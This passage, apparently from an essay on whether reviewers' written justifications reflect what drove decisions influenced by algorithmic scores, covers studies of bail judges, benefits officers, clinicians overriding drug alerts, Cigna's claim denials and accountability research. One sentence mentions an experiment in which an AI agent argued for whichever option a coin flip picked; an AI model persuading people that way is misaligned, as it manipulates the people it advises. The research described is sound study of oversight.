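| Neither problem | 0.0 | Holds 10% | Holds 10% |
| Missing papers only | 0.4 | Holds 42% | Holds 42% |
| Income discrepancy only | 0.6 | Holds 58% | Holds 58% |
| Both problems | 1.0 | Holds 90% | Holds 90% |

The two officers work in different ways but leave identical records. Ten thousand more decisions would not help tell them apart, because the score changes only when the facts do. A regression that includes all three inputs can divide the influence among them in infinitely many ways that fit the records equally well.

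Real scores usually duplicate the facts less exactly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that some American judges see before deciding on bail, combines nine factors with fixed weights, and judges may also consider things it leaves out. With such a score, a regression can estimate the score's influence separately from that of the facts, but the estimate depends heavily on the few cases in which the two point in different directions. In those cases, the reviewer is also likely to have noticed something that nobody coded, such as a letter from the claimant's sister.

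### Altering the score at random

To tell apart the two officers, whose past records are identical, the office can break the link between the score and the facts. It prepares a set of test claims and randomly assigns each one a displayed score of 0.2 or 0.9, whatever is in the file. With enough claims, the two groups will contain much the same mix of discrepancies and missing papers. The officer who weighs the facts will then hold about the same share of each group, while the officer who follows the score will hold about 26% of the claims marked 0.2 and 82% of those marked 0.9.

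The office can alter explanations in the same way. It could keep the score at 0.82 and randomly list either the earnings gap or the change of address as the main factor, using only claims that contain both. If officers who see the address listed write about the address but hold no more payments, the explanation supplied their wording without changing their decisions. If they also hold more payments, it affected both. (The experiment with data analysts, whose AI agent argued for whichever option a coin flip picked, used the same logic. So, by accident, did the fault that displayed wrong scores to child-protection workers in Allegheny County.)

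Test claims have two drawbacks. Officers should be told that some of their files are tests, but they may then take more care than they would with real flagged claims under time pressure. The result is also an average, so it can show that an officer tends to follow the score, but not that the score decided a particular claim.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a way to make single justifications easier to test. Each record would state what would have reversed the decision, for example "Would have held if the payslips had shown undeclared work". Somebody would later change that fact and check whether the decision changed as predicted. Lumbroso designed the test for AI agents, which can start again on an altered case without remembering the original. An officer would remember it, so the office would have to give her a similar case instead, which would make the test less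 exact.

Because courts can hardly show judges false scores about real defendants, a field trial can instead withhold true scores at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first such trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, but they made errors about reoffending at roughly the same rate as judges who did not receive it. A trial like this can estimate the score's average effect, but showing whether judges acknowledged that effect would also require their written reasons.

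### A gender bias that few people noticed

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, altered the recommendations in a hiring experiment. They analyzed data from 294 people recruited online to play hiring managers. Participants chose between 20 pairs of candidates on their own, 20 more with advice from what they believed was an AI, and a final 20 on their own. The advice actually came from a simple rule. Whenever a man competed with a woman, it recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, even if the other candidate had the higher total score.

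When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the advice around 70% of the time. If the advice had made no difference, they should have agreed with it about half the time, since the experimenters had decided in advance which gender it would favour. At the end, participants could say whether they had noticed anything about the AI. Only 8 of the 294 mentioned a systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at how it chose, suggesting for example that it gave most weight to education or favoured the candidate on the left.

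This is good evidence that people can miss a bias in advice that influences them, but weaker evidence about whether they know their own reasons. Some participants may have noticed the bias and skipped the question. A participant could also have accurately given "I went with the AI" as their reason without realising that the AI favoured men.

Kuhl and Bush did not ask participants to justify their choices, so they could not compare people's stated reasons with what influenced them. But half the participants received explanations that they could easily have used as justifications. For instance, the software told them that the losing candidate would have won with a higher education score. This was another unfaithful system explanation, because the rule was actually based on gender.

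The advice also seemed to affect some choices after participants stopped receiving it. Among 130 participants whose choices allowed a fair comparison, those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. The groups were small, so the reversal needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, a reviewer's decisions could reflect an old system's bias even when the case file contains no recommendation.

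### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

People can follow discriminatory advice even when they know it is discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The setting was artificial, but the applicants were real people who had done an adding task and played a lending game. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well at the task or repaid generously in the game.

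One group worked alone, another received recommendations from a statistical model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then regressed the choices on the applicants' characteristics.

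Professionals working alone tended to favour women and Germans, while those using the discriminatory model leaned against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. Participants followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

In all three groups, people who had said they preferred a type of applicant were more likely to choose that type. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode fair advice partly to suit these preferences. The preferences had about as much influence with either model as without one, so the fair model reduced one bias in the advice but did not make people less inclined to act on their own biases.

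What the professionals said about their own preferences predicted their choices to some extent, so they were not simply inventing those preferences. This is encouraging for written justifications, but the professionals gave only general ratings, in a confidential experiment, before they began choosing. They never had to explain why they picked one applicant over another. A bank employee who prefers German borrowers might admit it to a researcher and still write "stronger interview" in a customer's file.

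Thirteen volunteers in follow-up interviews saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If reviewers think this way, their written justifications may describe the organisation's policy better than their own judgement.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Virginia's courts have used a statistical score to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely receive an alternative to prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used it. Dyevre discusses their study, as do Shahvaroughi and Lumbroso. Race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. For instance, the score counted youth as a risk, but judges tended to be more lenient towards young people than the recommendation. Black defendants received sentences 12–24%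 longer than White defendants with the same risk score.

The gap hardly changed when the researchers used an alternative score that took race into account, which makes it less likely that judges were correcting for a score that underestimated the risk posed by Black defendants. Race could still be a proxy for something the judges saw in court that the data did not include. The study also does not establish that introducing the score widened the gap.

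Judges could accept or ignore the recommendation without writing a reason. As Lumbroso describes it, the recommendation appeared as a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines. Judges had to write a reason only if they went outside the guideline range, and a recommendation for an alternative widened that range to include both the alternative and the usual custodial sentence.

The researchers thus had no stated reasons for these choices to compare with their regression, so the results cannot show whether judges would have concealed the influence of race or been unaware of it. Lumbroso acknowledges that the results also do not show that a reason field would have narrowed the gap. A judge could have written "unstable employment" in one case and "no family support" in the next, and both could have been true. Anyone reviewing the decisions would have had to compare many sentences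 to see that Black defendants with the same scores were serving longer terms.

Regression can also suggest that a judge's likely reason was sincere but poor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who made bail decisions with a risk score. Some judges improved on the score when they overrode it. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct before trial. If one of these judges had written "Lives out of state, may not return", that could well have been the real reason for the decision.

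## Do written reasons match the facts and what reviewers did next?

Outsiders can check much of a written justification without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. They can check whether its facts are true. For example, if a judge wrote "Lives out of state, may not return," anyone with the court file can look up the defendant's address, though it is hard to find out whether the judge was sincere. Outsiders can also check whether the reviewer did what the justification promised, whether the reviewer spent enough time on the case to have done the review it describes, and whether the same sentence appears in files that have little in common.

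Suppose the officer in the invented benefits office releases a payment and writes, "Payslips match. Will get corrected return from employer by Friday." An auditor can open the payslips, look for the corrected return the following week, check the event log for how long she had the file open, and search her other cases for "Payslips match".

### Facts that anyone can look up

If the auditor finds no payslips on the file, the officer's reason has no support there, and a tribunal should not rely on it. But the officer may have seen the payslips at the front desk and forgotten to scan them, or typed the note into the wrong claim. The claimant may have been entitled to the payment anyway. The auditor would need more evidence than one missing document to show that the officer made the fact up.

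A reason can also be factually correct and still not justify the decision. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described a patient whose health insurer, Cigna, refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. He appealed, and a Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency. That was apparently correct, but the test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and he did. An independent reviewer later judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

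Researchers at a large American hospital checked one stated reason for overriding software warnings against patients' charts. Software in its six intensive care units used fixed rules to warn clinicians about risky drug orders, and one of the coded reasons for overriding a warning was "Inaccurate warning". *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) reports that clinicians chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides over five months in 2016. A pharmacist and a research assistant then read the charts for the 93 that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions, and independently judged whether each override was appropriate.

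| Type of warning | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 (0%) |
| All three | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The zero is weaker evidence against the doctors than it seems, because the two readers counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of harm, however rare. Nearly every real interaction meets that test, and the researchers acknowledge that few interaction warnings could have counted as inaccurate. Most of these warnings concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. A doctor might have used "inaccurate" to mean that the interaction was unlikely to matter in a closely monitored patient, but the readers would still have marked the override as inappropriate.

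The allergy figure probably makes the doctors' reasons look more accurate than they were, because the readers judged whether the override was appropriate, not whether the label fitted it. In 30 of the 40 appropriate cases, the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction, for which the menu had another entry, "Patient tolerated before". Only five cases involved a mistaken match between ingredients. In one, somebody had recorded a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected just one of the 48 allergy entries while the patient was in intensive care, so the same warning could appear again for most of these patients.

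It is also unclear how much the label helps predict whether an override was appropriate once the type of alert is known. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, including a broader one of intensive care in which 83.4% of allergy overrides were appropriate. On that comparison, an allergy override marked "Inaccurate warning" was about as likely to be appropriate as any other allergy override.

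Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied a hospital with older, home-built prescribing software, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. Poly and colleagues give the appropriate share as 98.0% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 62.0% for drug-interaction alerts. An auditor who can read only a few hundred reasons at such a hospital should start with the kidney and age alerts.

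These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers count as appropriate. For drug interactions, the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed include results of 12% and 84%. The 12% comes from an earlier outpatient study by Nanji's group. Within each study, the people judging the charts usually agreed closely, which is evidence that they applied the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right.

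### Promises to monitor

In many coded reasons, the reviewer promises to do something, so checking them means finding out what happened after the override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) is the clearest attempt to do this. It studied working prescribers at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, from 2009 to 2011. Rule-based software warned the prescribers about drug interactions, using rules the hospitals had already pruned to reduce false alarms. To override a serious warning, a prescriber had to choose from five coded reasons. Two were promises, one to monitor the patient and one to change the dose. The other three were that the patient had taken both drugs together before without trouble, that no other drug would do, and "Other".

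Prescribers overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts. Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts. A physician and a pharmacist judged 158 of these 496 overrides inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination put the patient at risk of serious harm.

A pharmacist then read the charts for the other 338 to see whether the prescriber had done what they wrote in the reason. Each test had a deadline, such as three days for methotrexate levels and two weeks for digoxin levels. A physician independently read 80 of the charts and agreed closely with the pharmacist.

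| Coded reason | Overrides checked | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | An order for the test before the deadline | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The recommended dose, or suitable monitoring and any necessary change if the alert gave no dose | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time since the patient started the newer drug (five half-lives) | 63 (80.8%) |
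| Other, with nothing typed | 80 | A possible reason in the notes | 70 (87.5%) |

The paper reports that prescribers carried out the intended action in 63.3% of cases overall, but this figure includes reasons in which they promised nothing. They kept 64 of their 156 promises to monitor or to adjust a dose (41%).

Entries marked "Other" were the least informative in the record, yet the pharmacist could usually find a possible reason in the notes. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had received both drugs together before, so the prescriber could probably have chosen "already tolerated". A blank reason field is therefore weak evidence that the prescriber had no reason.

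A missing test does show that the patient did not get the recommended monitoring from these practices in time. This matters for the patient's safety whatever the prescriber meant to do. But it doesn't show that the promise was insincere, because there are several innocent explanations:

- Somebody else did the monitoring. Patients could also see doctors outside the hospitals' network, whose tests might not appear in the charts.
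- The plan changed. A patient who stopped one of the drugs after two days no longer needed a test in week three.
- No listed reason fitted. A prescriber who thought the interaction was trivial had no code for that, and may have chosen a promise as the nearest thing.

In some hospitals, a doctor who overrides an alert could reasonably expect somebody else to check the decision. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overridden alerts about very severe interactions. They recommended a change in 3.2% of those overrides, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. In six of the 18 comments under "Other" in the Harvard practices, prescribers wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug.

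Still, these explanations would have to account for 78 missing tests out of 121. The criteria were fairly lenient, since an order for the test was enough. The software also let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode the alert, so many could have done what they promised right away. Slight and colleagues suspect that some prescribers picked a reason at random to get past the screen.

Follow-through varied by job. Staff physicians carried out the action in 67 of 143 cases (47%), nurses in 49 of 59 (83%) and medical assistants in 33 of 34 (97%). But the comparison doesn't account for the different reasons each group gave, and there were only five medical assistants.

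The 35.5% should not be treated as a general rate of unkept promises to monitor. Prescribers who override the most alerts may well be less careful than their colleagues. The figure also leaves out 97 promises that the pharmacist did not follow up. These came with overrides the panel had already judged inappropriate, so monitoring may have mattered most for those patients. The data are about fifteen years old and come from one health system.

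The alerts also followed fixed rules, and each recommended something specific. A statistical model may give a patient a high risk score without recommending a test, so an auditor would first have to decide what "will monitor" committed the doctor to.

The same phrases remain common in hospital records. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 6,551 overrides by doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. The doctors promised to monitor in 33.0% of them and to adjust the dose in 27.1%. The researchers conclude that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58% of the alerts. But the researchers did not check whether any monitoring followed, so their evidence shows only that doctors often chose these entries.

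### What a reviewer can do in 1.2 seconds

Time records can show that a review could not have happened as described. If a benefits officer writes that she compared five payslips with the employer's return, but the log shows the file open for four seconds, she did not make the comparison in that session, though she might have made it the day before. Long times prove even less, because a file can stay open while the officer is at lunch.

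The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna. Its rule-based PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists the diagnoses for which the company will pay for a given test or treatment. If the codes on a doctor's bill match the list, the software pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, who can sign a denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

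Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials is revealing without it. According to a company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for 42 eight-hour days, that would have left ten seconds per claim. Nobody can read a patient's records in ten seconds. (ProPublica says that Cigna did not answer detailed questions about these numbers.)

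But ten seconds might be enough to see that a billing code is missing from a list, and Cigna's defence depends on that being the relevant task. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say that the medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the letters to patients gave specific reasons, including the policy applied.

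Cigna adds in its public reply that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. The company also objects to the word "algorithm", and Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is one. That denial seems hard to justify because the software applies a fixed procedure to every claim, though it is fair to say that it involves no machine learning.

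An average over a batch can also leave out work a doctor did beforehand. A medical director could spend an afternoon studying the evidence on vitamin D tests, decide the list was sound, and then apply it to thousands of claims in minutes. An honest reason for those denials would be "The diagnosis on the bill is not on our list for this test." But the letter to the patient in ProPublica's story said the test was not "medically necessary", which many people would take to mean that a doctor had considered their case.

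Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' allegations, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the order does not establish how long the doctors actually took.

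The patients also lost part of the case because of Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had no such letters for three of the six patients who sued. The patients offered no evidence against this, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled those three patients' insurance claims. He also dismissed all six patients' claim for unpaid benefits.

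A third plaintiff whose claims had survived left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Later that month, the parties reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They also proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

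### The same sentence in unlike cases

When the same sentence appears in hundreds of files, the reviewers may have been careless, but the cases may also have been alike. At the teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the very severe interaction alerts. Doctors could have given the same reason for most of those alerts without being careless. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the sentence also appears in cases where it doesn't fit.

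Suppose two benefits officers each release 200 payments and write "Payslips match" on 70 of them. An auditor sorts the files by whether they contain any payslips.

| Officer | "Payslips match" where the file has payslips | "Payslips match" where it has none |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 120 (2%) |
| Second officer | 28 of 80 (35%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |

The first officer's use of the sentence depends on what is in the file, while the second officer is equally likely to write it whether or not there are payslips. A simple count of how often each officer uses the sentence would not show this difference. The second officer's sentence gives no information about the payslips, and 42 of that officer's files need another look.

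The intensive-care study used a weaker version of this check. The doctor who chose "Inaccurate warning" most often did so for 39% of their overrides. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* treats this as a sign that doctors chose the reason deliberately, since a default answer would appear more often. But a doctor could also vary the answers without thinking. The menu had up to six reasons, and someone clicking at random among six would choose each about 17% of the time. It would have been more useful to know whether this doctor chose "Inaccurate warning" more often when the warning was inaccurate.

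If a language model drafts the reasons, varied wording does not show that the reviewer took care. The auditor would then have to compare the claims themselves, for instance by marking every justification that mentions matching payslips, whatever the wording.

Even the second officer may have reviewed the claims properly. Perhaps the software requires a reason, the list has no entry for "Employer confirmed by phone", and the officer picks the closest option. To find out, the auditor could ask the employers in the 42 files without payslips whether the declared earnings were correct. If nearly all the earnings were correct, and the claims the officer held have real discrepancies, the officer evidently based the decisions on unrecorded information.

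## Does having to write a justification improve the decision?

Having to write a justification may make an officer examine each claim more carefully, even if the justification itself is of little use to an auditor. For example, an officer might write "Payslips match" whether or not a claim includes payslips.

Having to write a justification could improve the decision in several ways. An officer who would otherwise have clicked "hold" within seconds has to stay on the screen longer, and she may use the time to open the file. When she tries to write down her reason, she may notice that she has none except the algorithm's score. If she expects a tribunal to read the note, she may think of the objection a claimant would raise and check it before deciding.

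Having to write a justification could also make the decision worse. If a reviewer has already decided to hold a payment, she will look for facts to justify the hold, and most files contain something she can use. Writing also takes effort, and if the form requires a reason only for overrides, as the Home Office's does, she can avoid that effort by accepting the flag.

### Students who had to give reasons

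*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), published this September, reports an experiment that tested the requirement to write a justification on students in a data science course at an American university. The students had up to 20 minutes to draft a short proposal for analysing educational data, and took about 12 on average. GPT-4.1, a language model, then made eight suggestions for improving each draft, four sound and four flawed by design. The flawed suggestions were a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that left the main hypothesis until after a long background section.

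The main comparison covers 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Half of them, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | No reasons required (65 students) | Reasons required (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
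| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, all other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students accepted sound AI suggestions 16 percentage points more often than flawed ones when they didn't have to give reasons, and 45 points more often when they did. Having to give reasons cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73%, while the small rise for sound suggestions could easily be chance. The requirement therefore didn't just make students warier of the AI, which would have lowered acceptance of both kinds. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one obvious mistake.

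Another 62 students could accept the whole list with one click, and 32% of them did. That is almost the same as the 31% among students who had to decide on each suggestion but gave no reasons, so the extra clicks alone seem to have made very little difference. Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to being asked for a reason. But the students who gave reasons also took more than twice as long, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of time. A better test would include a group that had to write something equally long without evaluating the suggestion. Asking for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions deserved suspicion.

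All the students saw a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, and those who gave no reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI and similarly finds that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though there are few studies of them.

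### Better decisions with thin reasons

Tao and colleagues also read what students had written about the flawed suggestions. Students who accepted one most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a rule of thumb without asking whether it suited their proposal. "Extra evidence always nice," one wrote about the suggestion with the fictitious references. Some repeated the AI's claims, especially its claim that the badly ordered structure would make the proposal flow better. Only a few students related the suggestion to their own argument in any depth, and they missed the flaw too.

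Many of the reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions were no better. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for all four. The most common objection to the dubious theory was that it contradicted the student's hypothesis or had nothing to do with it. Of the 24 students who said this, 18 gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be factually wrong, and not all of them had checked. One student who apparently had checked wrote that the journal's name "sounds fabricated". Students did much better with the illogical reading of results, and most of those who rejected it had found the error. They could find it by reading the suggestion carefully, whereas recognizing a fictitious reference takes a search or some knowledge of the field.

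The decisions improved although many of the justifications were shallow. A student who wrote "Not really necessary" four times had made four correct decisions. She may have thought carefully without writing down her reasoning, or the requirement may have slowed her enough to notice that something was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people can reject an answer without finding the error in it, so they want researchers to measure doubt and checking separately from reliance. The shallow justifications for accepting flawed suggestions all come from cases where the requirement failed, so we can learn little from them about what it did when it worked.

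The benefits office's reason field may therefore improve decisions even if most of the recorded reasons are poor. To find out, the office would have to compare decisions made with and without the field, ideally on claims where it knows the right answer. But bad reasons can still lead to bad decisions later. A student who rejected the dubious theory because it argued against her position might reject a good counterargument next time for the same reason.

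Results from students in one class are weak evidence about professional reviewers. These students judged eight suggestions about their own drafts in a single sitting, for no grade, with no supervisor and no one else's income at stake. Half the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than current models normally produce. An officer who fills in the same reason field forty times a morning could settle on a stock phrase within a week. But the requirement might also help officers more than it helped the students. Tao and colleagues suspect that it mostly helps people who already know enough to spot a problem, and an experienced officer probably knows the benefit rules better than most of these students knew theories of learning.

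### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

A trial of antibiotic prescribing that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016 provides better evidence about working professionals. It ran between 2011 and 2014 and covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers looked at prescriptions for adults with colds, acute bronchitis, flu and similar infections that antibiotics do not help. They randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months.

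The researchers called one of the measures "accountable justification". When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, rule-based software displayed the prescribing guideline and a prompt to enter a reason in free text. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the field blank, the record showed "no justification given". A clinician who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

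In practices with this prompt, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in practices with no intervention, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because all the clinicians had been trained on the guidelines and knew they were in a study. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, puts the extra fall due to the prompt at 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). An earlier pilot by the researchers who ran this trial found no significant effect, but it was so small that its results were compatible with the odds of prescribing either halving or doubling.

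The researchers then followed the practices for a year after switching the measures off. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reported the results in October 2017:

| Measure during the trial | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives to antibiotics | 7.4% | 8.8% |
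| Monthly email comparing clinicians with the best performers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

These rates come from a model that adjusted for the other measures, so the starting figures differ slightly from the trial's final ones. The justification group's advantage over practices with no measure shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. If writing reasons had taught clinicians to think differently about antibiotics, more of the effect should have lasted. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed the prompts had gone. The group that received comparison emails, which required no writing, still did significantly better than practices with no measure.

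*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a recent review of trials involving children, similarly found that measures that included accountability and feedback on performance reduced prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

The trial shows that requiring a written reason can change what busy professionals do over 18 months, but not that it makes them reason better. Some clinicians may have realised as they began typing that they had no reason, and cancelled the order. Others may have cancelled because typing was a nuisance, or because they didn't want colleagues to see a weak excuse. All these cancellations count as successes, since the guideline was nearly always right about these infections.

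Tao's students had to give a reason whichever answer they chose, but the clinicians could avoid writing one by choosing the option that didn't require it. A benefits office that copied the antibiotic prompt and required reasons only for overrides would probably get fewer overrides, whether or not the flags were right. If most of its flags were wrong, its decisions would get worse. The Polish job centres had a requirement of this kind, and their counsellors almost never changed a profile.

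### What reviewers expect from the reader

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, and the most common effect was that people took longer to decide.

Taking longer over a decision doesn't always improve it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which people who were held accountable estimated probabilities more realistically and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other studies, accountability made people defend failing decisions or give weight to barely relevant details. A benefits officer who expects an inspection might mention everything in the file, including a claimant's recent holiday, and end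 up treating the holiday as evidence.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. They found that the helpful kind is quite specialised, and Tetlock described it in an interview with Government Executive (2017) as "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People need to know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They also need to respect the person they will answer to, not know what that person thinks, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

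An earlier experiment shows why timing and audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. The researchers told some of this second group that the person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and gave the rest no description. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half did so afterwards. Coders rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A purely one-sided answer scored 1, and one that recognised both sides without connecting them scored 3.

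| Person they expected to face | Complexity of thoughts written before committing | Complexity of thoughts written after committing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet taken a position and did not know the views of the person they expected to face. Once they had taken a position, expecting to face someone made their thinking simpler, apparently because they were collecting arguments to support it.

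People who knew the views of the person they expected to face tended to move towards them, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, their positions averaged 5.49 when they expected to face a liberal, 4.37 when they expected a conservative, and 4.80 when they expected nobody. Much of the shift disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues took account of the thoughts people had written, so it looks as if people partly persuaded themselves. The researchers had predicted that people would adjust their opinions almost automatically, with little thought.

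The opinions in this experiment had no right answer, and complex thinking isn't necessarily correct. Even the highest average, 2.05, is low on the scale. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how people prepare to justify themselves, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions.

The evidence from professionals is more mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported *feeling* accountable checked the automation more, but they may simply have been more conscientious, and the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability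 sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

### A manager who prefers acceptance

Suppose the benefits officer's manager has a target for recovered overpayments and visibly disapproves whenever someone releases a flagged claim. The officer then knows her manager's view before she opens the file. If she has to write her reasons before deciding, Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that she may persuade herself to hold the payment. If she writes them afterwards, she will probably just defend whatever she has decided. Either way, the note could look thoughtful, and the manager would have little reason to question it.

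A manager can convey such a preference without telling the officer directly. For example, an officer who knows that Home Office managers must report "too many" rejections can guess which decisions will attract attention.

The office could have someone outside the manager's team read a random sample of holds and releases, without telling officers in advance what that person thinks of the model. It could also require officers to give a reason whether they hold or release, by putting the question "What did you check, and what did you find?" above the two buttons and keeping the buttons inactive until the officer answers. These changes wouldn't help much if the manager still decided promotions by counting holds.

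Rewarding officers only for the quality of their notes would also be a mistake. Tetlock and Mellers report a common worry that systems which judge people only on their procedures turn into rituals, with staff putting their effort into looking rigorous. But people judged only on results can be unlucky, or can make their figures look better by choosing easy cases. The benefits office could sensibly combine the two by reading some of the notes and investigating a sample of the claims to see which decisions were right.

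### Judging before the recommendation appears

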